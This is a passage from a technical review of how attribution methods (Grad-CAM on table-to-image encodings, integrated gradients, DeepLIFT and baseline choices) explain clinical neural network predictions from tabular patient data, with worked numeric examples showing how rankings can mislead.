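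Networks designed for photographs make the problem worse. Oh and colleagues used VGG16, which usually takes a 224 × 224 pixel input. For an input of that size, its last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 positions, each with a receptive field 196 pixels wide. If a 5 × 5 grid were enlarged to fit, each variable would fill a square about 45 pixels wide, so a position near the centre would draw on more than four of the five columns and as many of the rows. Hardly any position would reflect only one variable, even though the heatmap would have more positions than there are variables.

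### Variables over time

For repeated measurements, the usual layout is a matrix with one row per variable and one column per time step. Combining successive time steps makes sense, but a 3 × 3 filter also combines three variables just because they happen to be in adjacent rows. The DIC model avoided this by using filters that each covered a single variable.

Another way to limit the mixing is to take the heatmap from an early layer. *Predicting seizure episodes and high-risk events in autism through adverse behavioral patterns* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the first convolutional layer of a network that predicts the following day's dangerous events from behavioural records, because that layer's feature maps relate directly to the input. Each heatmap position then covers only one filter's window, so the heatmap shows more accurately where a pattern is. It shows less accurately how the network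 uses the pattern, because everything the later layers do with a filter's output, in any row and on any day, is averaged into a single gradient weight for that filter.

To rank variables, researchers must also reduce each row to one number, and how they do this can reverse the order. If potassium has heatmap values of 0, 0 and 1 on three days and creatinine has 0.4 on each day, creatinine has the higher mean (0.4 against 0.33) but potassium has the higher maximum. A clinician watching for a sudden change would care more about the maximum.

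### Images made from tables

Several methods try to replace the arbitrary order with a meaningful one by putting similar variables close together in an image. In DeepInsight, Sharma and colleagues describe each variable by its values across all training patients. A dimension-reduction technique such as t-SNE then places the variables on a plane, keeping similar ones close. The software finds the smallest rectangle around the points, turns it upright and divides it into pixels. Each patient's values set the brightness of the pixels.

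Variables that fall on the same pixel are averaged, which happens often with thousands of genes. Sharma and colleagues put 60,483 genes into a 200 × 200 image, which has only 40,000 pixels. If two variables share a pixel, the network receives the same pixel value for a patient with values of 2 and 0 as for one with 1 and 1. It responds equally to a change in either variable, so it is correct to give them equal gradients. But giving them equal contributions is wrong for the first patient, because the whole signal comes from one variable, and no heatmap can recover which.

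REFINED and IGTD avoid shared pixels. Bazgir and colleagues start REFINED with a statistical version of multidimensional scaling, which looks for positions whose distances match the differences between variables, and allow at most one variable per pixel. The algorithm then swaps neighbours as long as the match improves. Zhu, Brettin and colleagues (2021), in *Converting tabular data into images for deep learning with convolutional neural networks*, introduced IGTD, which fills every pixel with exactly one variable. It ranks all pairs of variables by how different they are and all pairs of pixels by how far apart they are. If rᵢⱼ is the rank of a pair of variables and qᵢⱼ the rank of the pair of pixels they occupy, the algorithm tries to minimise

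error = Σ |rᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ|, summed over all pairs.

At each step, the algorithm picks the variable it has gone longest without considering for a swap, finds the swap that would lower the error most, and makes it if the improvement is large enough. Creatinine and urea, which usually rise together, would probably end up side by side. The image also depends on how the difference between variables is measured. Zhu and colleagues used Euclidean distance, while *Image generator for tabular data based on non-Euclidean metrics for CNN-based classification* (2026) explores alternatives, each of which can produce a different image from the same table.

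TINTO also places variables by similarity and rounds their coordinates to whole pixels. One version then blurs the image, which spreads each variable over its neighbours before the image reaches the network.

Placing similar variables together makes the mixing less harmful for broad conclusions. If heat leaks from creatinine to urea, a clinician who concludes that the network relies on kidney function is still right. But the layout doesn't help identify which of the two the network uses, which a hospital needs to know before it drops the urea test. This question matters most for correlated variables, because the data alone can't answer it.

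DeepInsight, REFINED and IGTD also mainly suit datasets with many features and work poorly with few, according to *Prostate Cancer Diagnosis via Visual Representation of Tabular Data* (2024). A panel of twenty blood tests, for example, has few variables to arrange by similarity.

### From active regions to genes

*DeepFeature* is the most explicit attempt to read such an image back as variables. Sharma, Lysenko and colleagues (2021) applied it to more than 6,000 tumour samples from ten types of cancer, with 19,086 genes per sample.

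1. Turn each sample into an image with DeepInsight. An optional step called Snowfall moves genes that share a pixel to empty pixels nearby.
2. Enlarge or shrink the image to 227 × 227 pixels and train a convolutional network to recognise the type of cancer.
3. Compute a class activation map for each sample and keep the region above a threshold.
4. Merge the regions of all samples with the same cancer, so that a pixel counts if it was active in any of them.
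5. List every gene located in the merged region.
6. If the list is too long, repeat the procedure with only those genes.

The network ends in global average pooling, so the averaging that distorts Grad-CAM elsewhere does not distort it here. The later steps are the problem. A pixel in the region may represent one gene, several genes or none, and step 5 includes every gene in the region, whether or not the network uses it. The output is therefore an unranked set of genes from an active region.

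Merging the regions also tends to produce long lists. Suppose noise activates an irrelevant pixel in 1% of samples, independently in each sample. With 600 samples of one cancer, the chance that the pixel enters the merged region is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%. Real heatmaps are not independent, since samples of the same cancer resemble each other, but adding samples still cannot shorten the list.

The layout had a large effect on gene selection. With t-SNE and Snowfall, the procedure selected 1,806 genes. With PHATE, another method for placing points on a plane, it selected 1,569. The number for a single cancer ranged from 24 to 621 with PHATE, compared with 930 to 1,450 with t-SNE and Snowfall. The accuracies were nearly the same, at 97.9% and 96.8%. A gene's presence on a list therefore depends on a choice that has nothing to do with its biology. This doesn't prove that either list is wrong,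 because two networks can reach similar accuracy with different genes.

To support their gene lists, Sharma and colleagues report that the selected genes belonged to known cancer pathways more often than genes chosen by logistic regression, which is evidence that the lists are plausible. They also report that the selected genes gave accurate predictions, but a random forest reached 92.8% accuracy with 1,000 genes chosen only because they vary a lot. Tumours from different organs are easy to tell apart, so high accuracy from a subset reveals little about which genes the original network relied on. *Advances in AI and machine learning for predictive medicine* (Sharma, Lysenko and colleagues, 2024), a later review by the same group, mentions newer versions of DeepInsight that put overlapping variables in separate image layers to avoid averaging them, but still describes interpreting such networks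 as an open challenge.

### One bar per variable

Another approach gives each variable enough space to make its location unambiguous. *Barttender* (Singla, Isaac and Patel, 2024) draws each variable as a grey bar, with darker shades for higher values and red for missing ones. It attaches the bars to a chest X-ray, or to a blank image to test the clinical variables alone, and trains the image network DenseNet-121 on the result.

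The bars take up about 20% of an image of 224 × 224 pixels. If eight bars share that strip side by side, each is less than six pixels wide. The last feature maps of DenseNet-121 have only 7 × 7 positions, each 32 pixels wide, so a Grad-CAM heatmap from that layer could not separate them. Singla and colleagues instead used input gradients and integrated gradients, which score every pixel. They blur the scores slightly, keep the 10% of pixels with the highest values, and compute for each bar

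score = mean intensity of the kept pixels in the bar × (overlap of the bar with the kept pixels ÷ area covered by either).

They rank the variables by the average of this score over all test patients, which they call gIoU. The factor in brackets prevents a bar with a few very bright pixels from outranking one that is bright all over.

Singla and colleagues tested the method on 2,667 intensive-care cases, predicting an enlarged heart from eight variables. Without the X-ray, the network reached an AUC of 0.71, about the same as logistic regression at 0.70. The variable rankings were almost opposite. Integrated gradients put glucose first and age last for the network, while logistic regression put age first and glucose last. They conclude that the models learned different relationships, but an unfaithful ranking would produce the same disagreement, so the comparison can't show which explanation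 is right.

They also describe the method as independent of the order of the bars, because networks trained with each of the six orders of age, race and sex performed almost equally well. This does not show that the attributions are independent of order, since networks could perform equally well with every order while gIoU ranks the variables differently each time. The versions without X-rays also had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.50 is chance, so they had little predictive performance for the order to affect.

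### VG-TIE and the brightness of a pixel

*VG-TIE* (Chushig-Muzo, López-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) combines an image layout with Grad-CAM and presents the images as intrinsically interpretable. It expresses each value in standard deviations from the training average and fills in missing values with the median. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset. It orders the variables by their weights (loadings) in the first component and also uses loadings to assign each variable a fixed pixel. If two variables land on the same pixel, the software shifts them apart by one pixel.

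For each patient, the simpler version of the method draws a line between two variables if every value between them in the order is lower than both. With values of 3, 1 and 2, a line connects the first and the third, but it disappears if the middle value rises to 2.5. A second version also allows sloped lines, so it draws more of them. The image shows the lines in blue, high values as green spots and low values as red spots. The further a value is from the variable's average, the larger and brighter its spot, up to a maximum. A variable at its average appears black.

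Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested the encoding on six public datasets: diabetes (the Pima data), Parkinson's disease, breast cancer, spam, musk molecules and the biodegradation of chemicals. The datasets had 195 to 4,601 samples and 8 to 168 variables. The network was small, with three convolutional blocks and two fully connected layers. These are some of the average AUCs on the medical datasets.

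| Encoding | Diabetes | Parkinson's disease | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VG-TIE, simpler version | 0.814 | 0.928 | 0.995 |
| Combination | 0.818 | 0.916 | 0.989 |
| Bar chart | 0.811 | 0.907 | 0.991 |
| DeepInsight with t-SNE | 0.628 | 0.832 | 0.583 |
| IGTD | 0.564 | 0.540 | 0.768 |

The simpler version of VG-TIE came first on three of the six datasets, but its lead over plain bar charts on the diabetes data was far smaller than the variation between folds (about 0.03). The low scores for DeepInsight and IGTD fit the warning about small tables. However, DeepInsight's variants also scored as low as 0.35 on the spam data, well below chance, which suggests that some of the networks, trained with default settings, failed to learn properly.

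To explain a prediction, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues compute a Grad-CAM heatmap, read its value at each variable's pixel and multiply it by the pixel's brightness:

importance = heatmap value × brightness.

They average this product over all patients to rank the variables globally. They also average it within each class and subtract one average from the other, which gives a score for how differently a variable counts in, say, diabetics and non-diabetics.

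Because of the multiplication, a variable at its population average gets an importance near zero, however much the network relies on it. Its pixel is black, apart from a little blue that lines between other variables may add. This is a serious problem for a variable such as potassium, where both low and high values are dangerous. A network may assign a patient a low risk precisely because potassium is normal, and the method would give potassium almost no importance. One could defend this result for a linear model, since a variable at its average doesn't move the score away from that of an average patient.

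Brightness alone can also produce a ranking. Suppose the heatmap is flat, so it contains no information about the network, and brightness equals the distance from the average in standard deviations, capped at 1. The averages over a large cohort would be as follows.

| Variable | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis that half of the patients have | 1.00 |
| Laboratory value with a normal distribution | 0.63 |
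| Diagnosis that 2% of the patients have | 0.16 |

The rare diagnosis ranks last because the 98% of patients without it are only 0.14 standard deviations from the average. It would have this disadvantage in every comparison even if it were the strongest predictor in the model.

The same applies to differences between classes. Diabetics have higher glucose, and because they are the smaller group, their values lie further from the overall average. Their glucose pixels are therefore brighter, so even a flat heatmap would make glucose look important for diabetes.

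This weakens the main evidence for the rankings, which is their agreement with other methods. On the diabetes data, five rankings all put glucose first, and on the breast cancer data, all five ranked the size of the largest cells highly. Two of the five were versions of the Grad-CAM score, and two came from other models, a random forest and XGBoost. The fifth counted the lines at each variable and used neither the network nor the diagnoses. If a ranking made without the network agrees with one that is supposed to explain it, properties of the data may be responsible for both. Agreement about glucose is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because almost any method would find it. The cases where the rankings differ are more informative, such as pregnancies, which ranked high for the difference between classes but low in the tree models. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues take this as a sign that the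 network treats pregnancies differently, but that is hard to know without comparing the heatmap and the brightness separately.

Reading the heatmap at a single pixel is also imprecise. If each convolutional block halves the image, as is common, the last layer has 16 × 16 positions for 64 × 64 pixels. Two variables that the software has shifted one pixel apart then get almost the same heatmap value, and only their brightness separates them in the ranking. Changing one variable's value can also erase a line between two other variables, so the network learns about that variable partly from other places in the image.

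### What an average over patients hides

Almost all published rankings average the heatmaps of many patients. Averaging reduces random noise, but every patient's image has the same layout, so the effects of mixing, stretching and shared pixels remain. Averaging can even make a distorted ranking look more convincing, because a ranking that comes out the same in every large sample seems reliable.

An average also hides variables that matter a lot to a few patients. If lactate has a heatmap value of 1 in 10% of patients and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.1. It then ranks below a variable with a value of 0.3 in everyone, even though lactate dominates the prediction for those 10%. Similarly, when Singla and colleagues included the X-ray, the typical score of every clinical bar was close to zero, but in some patients a bar scored as high as the X-ray. Merging regions, as DeepFeature does, has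 the opposite bias because it keeps a gene that was active in a single sample.

The choice of class score also affects the ranking. The autism study computed every heatmap for the dangerous outcome. If a study uses the class that the network predicted for each patient, its average combines evidence for death in some patients with evidence for survival in others. A variable can then rank high without the ranking showing whether it raises or lowers the risk. Plotting the individual scores, as Singla and colleagues did, and separating patients by predicted outcome would reveal most of these problems with little extra work.

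### Whether clear meanings survive the grid

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) make a well-known argument in *Semantic match* that feature attribution is safer for tables than for images. They note that a single pixel means nothing on its own. People see a dog's head in a highlighted region, but they can't know whether the network responded to the head or to something else there. By contrast, any clinician understands a systolic blood pressure of 180 without looking at the other variables. If a method marks blood pressure as the main reason for a high risk, the clinician knows what the importance refers to and can decide whether it is reasonable, for instance because a drug explains the reading.

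Cinà and colleagues limit the claim to what the score refers to, not how a method calculates it. They add that an unfaithful explanation is useless even when its labels are clear. They consider time series an intermediate case, because single values have a meaning but how they change over time is harder to interpret.

The argument holds for methods that score each column of the original table. It does not necessarily hold for Grad-CAM on a grid, because Grad-CAM scores positions in a feature map. In the Pima example, the name "insulin" is clear, but the score next to it describes a weighted mixture of five variables. Converting the table to a grid produces the kind of data that Cinà and colleagues warn about, where only groups of cells have a meaning and the reader has to guess it.

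They propose a check for such cases that also works here. The reader states what the heatmap is supposed to mean, such as "the network relied on this patient's insulin result", and then asks whether that is true of every patient with a similar heatmap, and whether every patient of whom it is true has a similar heatmap. For the hypothetical patient above, the answer to the first question is no, because the heatmap peaked at insulin when there was no insulin result to rely on.

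Some designs preserve the link between positions and variables. A network whose filters never combine variables, such as the DIC model, keeps one position per variable, although Grad-CAM's averaging can still distort the score. IGTD and REFINED give each variable its own input pixel, so a method that scores input pixels directly, without blurring, can assign each score to one variable. Even such a method fails with DeepInsight's shared pixels or VG-TIE's lines, because those input cells do not represent single variables.

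## Gradient methods that score the input variables directly

Grad-CAM stops the gradient calculation at a feature map, so its scores have to be stretched and mapped back to the input variables. Other gradient methods continue the calculation through the earlier layers to the patient's own values, which gives each column of the table its own score. Most of these methods work for any differentiable network, with or without convolutional layers. Their scores still depend on choices that matter less for pixels, such as the unit of a blood test, the treatment of missing results and the patient used for comparison.

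### The input gradient and its units

Let y be the class score and xᵢ the patient's value for variable i. The input gradient is

gᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ.

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all input variables. A variable that the network ignores always gets a gradient of zero, but a variable that it uses can also get zero. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call implementation invariance in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

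The earlier linear score, −6.7 + 0.05 × age + 0.8 × creatinine + 0.6 × diabetes, uses creatinine in mg/dL. Many laboratories report it in µmol/L, and 1 mg/dL is 88.4 µmol/L. Converting the column and adjusting the weight to match leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the gradient for creatinine by 88.4.

| Variable | Gradient, creatinine in mg/dL | Gradient, creatinine in µmol/L | Gradient × input, either unit | Gradient × input, standardised |
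|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.70 | 0.60 |
| Creatinine | 0.8 | 0.009 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| Diabetes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Creatinine falls from first place to last because its unit changed. Most networks receive standardised values, so the gradient is per standard deviation and doesn't depend on the unit. If the standard deviations are 10 years and 0.6 mg/dL, age scores 0.50 and creatinine 0.48. The ranking then depends on how much each variable varies in the cohort. On a geriatric ward where everyone is between 75 and 85, the same formula would give age a much lower score.

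*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) presents a tabular model that ranks variables by their coefficients in the processed data and converts them to raw units only for display, so the conversion cannot change the ranking.

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a variable, not how much that variable contributed to the score. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained networks on simulated tables in which they knew each variable's true effect. Input gradients did not track how a variable's contribution changed from case to case, but they almost perfectly separated ten variables that affected the outcome from ten that didn't, as long as the effects were linear or the variables categorical. Gradients may therefore be useful for screening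 a model's inputs even where they poorly explain one patient's risk.

### Values at the average

Multiplying the gradient by the patient's value gives gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ, with almost no extra computation. For a linear model, this is the weight × value split. The choice of units no longer affects the score, because the conversion that divides the gradient by 88.4 also multiplies the value by 88.4.

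The choice of unit still matters when the units have different zero points. If a model's score rises by 1 for each degree Celsius, a temperature of 39 °C gets an attribution of 1 × 39 = 39. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 102.2 °F and the gradient is 1/1.8, so the attribution is 102.2/1.8 ≈ 56.8.

Standardisation also moves the zero point, because it changes the product to weight × (value − average). This is why the last two columns of the table differ. Any value at the cohort average therefore gets zero, much as it did in VG-TIE. A patient with the average creatinine of 1.2 would get zero for creatinine, and so would every patient whose missing result the software replaced with the average.

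### Flat risks and integrated gradients

Suppose a risk score rises with a test value up to 1 and is flat above that. For a patient with a value of 3, the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though the test value has raised the score as much as it can. This problem, called saturation, is probably common in clinical models, since many risks level off.

Thresholds cause the opposite error. If creatinine has no effect up to 1.2 mg/dL and then adds 3 to the model's output for each further mg/dL, gradient times input is 0 at 1.19 mg/dL and 3.63 at 1.21, where the actual contribution is 0.03. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe such jumps as a general fault of methods that use the gradient at a single point.

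Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, uses many points. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for absent or uninformative values. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient and averages the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

For the risk that levels off, with a baseline of 0 and a patient at 3, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest. The average gradient is 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives 1, which is the full rise in risk.

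The main guarantee of integrated gradients is completeness, which means the attributions add up to y(x) − y(x′). This follows from the chain rule, since each small step along the path changes the score by the sum of gradient × step over the variables, and the integral adds up these changes. The method also keeps implementation invariance and gives zero to variables the model doesn't use. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also lists affine scale invariance, which matters for laboratory data. Shifting or rescaling a variable doesn't change the attributions if the baseline and model change to match, so converting creatinine units or switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect the ranking.

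Completeness determines what the attributions add up to, but not how that total is divided among the inputs. If a model's score is the smaller of two test values, and a patient's values are 1 and 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns the whole score to the first test. Averaging each test's contribution over the orders in which the tests could be added, as SHAP does, gives each test half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

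Integrated gradients takes more computation than a single gradient because software replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced points, each of which needs its own gradient. In the example of the flat risk, five points give 0.6 instead of 1, and fifty give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral to within 5% on most networks, but they needed up to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference in the score and using more points if they don't. This check takes little computation, and a clinical study could easily report it.

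It also matters whether y is the raw score or the probability. The choice doesn't affect a ranking from a single gradient, as with Grad-CAM, but it can affect a ranking from gradients along a path, because the factor between the two gradients changes from point to point. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the raw score for another reason. If the score is the sum of two inputs and the baseline probability is 0.5, a patient with inputs of 50 and 0 has a probability near 1, and the first input gets the whole rise of about 0.5. A patient with inputs of 100 and 100 has nearly the same probability, so the two inputs share that rise and get about 0.25 each, even though each adds more to the score than the first patient's 50.

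### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids computing gradients repeatedly. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the patient's data, then compares the two runs at every unit. Under its Rescale rule, each nonlinear unit gets a multiplier equal to the change in its output divided by the change in its input. The multipliers pass backwards through the network as gradients would, and the contribution of variable i is its total multiplier times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

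A network can compute the flat risk as 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between a baseline of 0 and a patient at 3, 1 − x goes from 1 to −2, and the unit's output, max(0, 1 − x), goes from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the ratio of the output change to the input change, −1/−3, or 1/3. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the contribution is 1/3 × 3 = 1, the same as for integrated gradients.

DeepLIFT's contributions again add up to y(x) − y(x′), and computing them takes only one backward pass. However, DeepLIFT is not implementation invariant. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that produce identical outputs for every input but have different DeepLIFT attributions. The explanation can therefore depend partly on how the network was built, not just on the function it computes.

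In the example where the output is the smaller of two test values, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to one test, as integrated gradients does. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately and gives each test half the credit. The Rescale rule can also lose its advantage when the baseline is zero. Koenen and Wright point out that it then reduces to gradient times input if the network has no constants and its only units are ones that set negative values to zero.

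### Choosing the patient to compare with

The baseline decides what an attribution means. To see how much, take a model in which creatinine matters only above 1.2:

y = −6.4 + 0.05 × age + 3 × max(0, creatinine − 1.2) + 0.6 × diabetes.

The same 74-year-old diabetic with a creatinine of 1.5 has a score of −1.2. Integrated gradients gives the attributions below for four baselines. The healthy baseline keeps the patient's age but sets creatinine to 0.9 and removes the diabetes. The sample has four patients aged 50, 56, 66 and 76, with creatinine values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.1, one of whom has diabetes.

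| Baseline | Age | Creatinine | Diabetes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every variable | 3.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 5.20 |
| Average patient (62 years, 1.2 mg/dL, 25% diabetic) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| Healthy values at the same age | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Average over the four patients | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 1.275 |

Each baseline ranks the three variables in a different order, and all four attributions are exact. The differences come from the comparison alone.

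A baseline of zero is natural for photographs, where it means a black image. In raw clinical units, it means a newborn with no creatinine in the blood, and a 74-year-old patient's age dominates the attributions because it is far from zero. After standardisation, zero means the average patient. If a study reports only "a zero baseline", readers have to work out which baseline was used.

An average of patients may describe someone who could not exist, such as a person who is 25% diabetic, and an average of hospital patients is not a healthy reference. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue that a medical baseline should give the model no evidence of the disease, have clinically plausible values, and be close to the patient's own values. They generate such baselines with models that turn an image showing disease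 into a healthy version of it. On three medical imaging datasets, these baselines gave more faithful attributions than zeros, noise, blurring or samples of other patients.

They also prove that if the healthy version differs from the patient only in the features that cause the prediction, no other feature gets any credit. Likewise, in the third row of the table, age gets zero because the baseline holds it fixed, although the model relies on it. A healthy baseline therefore helps show what the disease contributes, but it hides every risk factor that the healthy version shares with the patient. Geiger and colleagues worked with images. For tabular medical records, they cite an earlier study that used integrated gradients with healthy baselines but did not compare those baselines with others.

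The last row is an example of GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, which uses many real patients as baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

EGᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)),

taken over reference patients x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. The software draws a patient and a position, computes one gradient, and repeats. The attributions add up to the difference between this patient's score and the average score. Creatinine gets only 0.225 in the example because one of the four reference patients has a much higher value, which raises the average. The average patient in the second row sits exactly at the threshold and hides this.

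Because the reference samples are drawn at random, the sum approaches its exact value only as more samples are drawn, and two runs can rank variables with similar scores differently. In an experiment in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) that used attributions to train sparser models, expected gradients needed more than 32 reference samples to outperform a method that computes a single gradient.

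Some researchers fit the baseline to the model instead. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles* (2021) did this for four networks and got a different baseline for each. Fitting the baseline saves the analyst from choosing one arbitrarily, but rankings from two training runs may then measure importance against different baselines.

### ISeeU, a mortality model explained at its inputs

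*ISeeU* (Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, 2019) shows what scoring the inputs can add to an early clinical convolutional network. The network predicted death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of 22,413 stays at a Boston hospital, with an AUC of 0.87. Its input for each patient was a table of 22 variables by 48 hours.

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez's network used filters that spanned 3, 6 or 12 hours and combined all 22 variables at once, as an image filter combines red, green and blue. Grad-CAM would have run on this network, but its heatmap would have had only a time axis. It could have marked the tenth hour as important without distinguishing blood pressure from potassium. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez used DeepLIFT, which gave each of the 22 × 48 inputs a signed score.

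For one patient who died, the model had predicted a 58% risk of death. The three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, raised the score most, and the patient's age of 20 lowered it most. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez call these features sensible, which is evidence that the attribution is plausible.

The hourly scores are harder to interpret. The table repeated fixed facts, such as age and type of admission, in each of the 48 hours, and DeepLIFT gave these identical copies different contributions, sometimes with opposite signs. Adding up a variable's contributions across the hours gives one number, but positive and negative contributions can cancel. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez therefore also plotted the positive and negative totals separately.

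They used the average of each variable as the baseline. In their data, the recorded bilirubin values had a mean of 3.1 and a median of 1.0, because a few patients had very high values. The usual upper limit is about 1.2 mg/dL. If the average stayed near 3.1 after they filled in the missing values, a patient with a bilirubin of 3.1 throughout would have got a contribution of zero despite a clearly abnormal liver test. Geiger and colleagues describe the same failure in images, where the baseline matches the diseased value and the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero where it should be large.

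### Missing values and the flags that mark them

Most of the values in the ISeeU table were imputed. Heart rate was missing in 8% of the hours, but bilirubin was missing in 98%, which leaves less than one measured hour per patient on average. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez copied each result forwards and backwards in time and used the cohort average for patients with no result at all. A single blood test could therefore fill 48 hourly cells, each with its own attribution. An hourly attribution map may highlight bilirubin at an hour when nobody drew blood, even one before the first test.

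Other models add a missing-value indicator, a column that is 1 when the test is missing. Suppose the network subtracts 0.7 from the score when C-reactive protein is missing, because doctors order the test when they suspect an infection. The missing value is filled in with the average, so its attribution is zero when the baseline is also the average. The indicator's attribution is −0.7 if the baseline is a patient with a result, and −0.42 if the baseline is the average of a cohort in which 40% of patients have no result.

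If the published ranking leaves out the missingness indicators, C-reactive protein seems unimportant. If it adds the scores for the value and its indicator together, readers may conclude that a low C-reactive protein reduced the risk when it was never measured. Listing the two separately avoids both mistakes and lets the clinician see whether the model relies on the patient's biology or on clinicians' test-ordering habits.

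### Diagnosis codes and embeddings

A diagnosis column contains only 0 and 1, but a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, such as from 1 to 1.01. A network can be flat near both values and steep in between, so a diagnosis can raise the score even though its gradient is zero for every patient. Koenen and Wright found that gradients for binary variables were often negatively correlated with the true effects, probably because the networks behaved oddly around 0 and 1. Integrated gradients is safer here because, if the patient and the baseline differ only in that diagnosis, completeness guarantees that the diagnosis is credited with the whole difference between the two predictions.

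Gradient times input also assigns zero to every absent diagnosis coded as 0. A model may give a patient a low risk mainly because they do not have heart failure, and the attribution will not show this. Standardising the codes fixes the problem, but many pipelines standardise laboratory values and leave the codes as 0 and 1. A zero baseline then compares creatinine with the average patient's level and diabetes with not having diabetes. In the linear example, leaving the codes unstandardised raises the attribution for diabetes from 0.45 to 0.60, level with age, without any change to the model.

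Variables with several categories also need a coding scheme. Koenen and Wright compared integer labels with schemes that use several columns, in 200 repetitions of their simulation. Integer labels made the attributions less accurate for methods with a zero baseline, and using the average as the baseline largely corrected this. With standardised measurements and one column per category, most methods other than plain gradients agreed closely with the true effects. When one variable has several columns, such as one for each of four types of admission, a ranking should add up their contributions before comparing the variable with others.

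Networks that handle thousands of diagnosis codes usually replace each code with an embedding, a list of perhaps 100 numbers learned during training. The code is a row number in a lookup table, so it has no gradient. The methods above can score each number in the embedding, and adding those scores gives the score for the code.

The usual baseline is an embedding of zeros, which represents no real diagnosis. Sundararajan and colleagues found it worked for text because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. This argument may not hold for health records. A rare diagnosis appears in few training examples, so its embedding may stay close to its random starting values whether or not the disease is dangerous.

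### Gradient-weighted attention

Transformers process a record as a sequence of tokens, which may be single codes or whole visits. In each layer, an attention matrix A sets how much each token draws on every other one. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, weight these matrices by their gradients. For layer b, they compute

Āᵦ = I + average over heads of max(0, ∇Aᵦ ⊙ Rᵦ),

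where the heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation, ∇Aᵦ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention matrix, and ⊙ multiplies entries at the same position. Rᵦ is a relevance score that a separate backward calculation assigns to each attention value. The identity matrix I accounts for the connections that carry each token past the attention step unchanged. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives one table, and the row of the token used for the prediction contains the scores.

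A simpler version uses the attention itself in place of Rᵦ. Suppose the prediction token gives lactate, age and glucose attention of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gradients are 2, 0 and −3. The products are 1, 0 and −0.6, and setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0. Age correctly gets zero, although attention alone would have given it 0.3. Glucose also gets zero even though it lowers the score, so protective variables are hidden, as they are in Grad-CAM. The scores also don't add up to the prediction, and the method uses no baseline.

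The method's advantage is speed. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on hospital records and found it about 15 times faster than integrated gradients computed with 50 points, and comparably faithful. Its resolution depends on what each token contains. If one token holds all the blood tests from a visit, the method can single out the visit but not the individual test.

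### Correlated variables and impossible patients

Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. If they always had the same standardised value, a network that computes 1 × creatinine would make the same predictions as one that computes 5 × creatinine − 4 × urea. For a patient with both values at 2, the first network gives creatinine a contribution of 2 and urea 0. The second gives creatinine 10 and urea −8. Each attribution is faithful to its network, but the second puts two kidney tests at the top of the ranking even though their contributions sum to only 2. Training on the same data could produce either network, so a ranking of correlated variables may change when a hospital retrains its model. Adding up the contributions of related tests gives the same total, 2, for both networks.

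SHAP can either break or preserve such correlations, as in the example of body mass index. Sarpong and Commey report the objection that breaking them tests the model on combinations that never occur and can give correlated variables implausibly large scores. Koenen and Wright's encouraging results don't settle the matter, because their simulated variables were independent and had no interactions.

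Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP can also evaluate the model on unrealistic patients, because they compute gradients at points between a baseline and the patient. Suppose a table contains creatinine and a kidney filtration rate that the laboratory calculates from it, roughly as 80 divided by creatinine. A healthy baseline has the values 1 and 80, and the patient has 4 and 20. Halfway along the straight line between them, creatinine is 2.5 and the rate is 50, but a real patient with a creatinine of 2.5 would have a rate of about 32. If diabetes and sex are coded as 0 or 1, they also take fractional values along the line wherever the patient and baseline differ.

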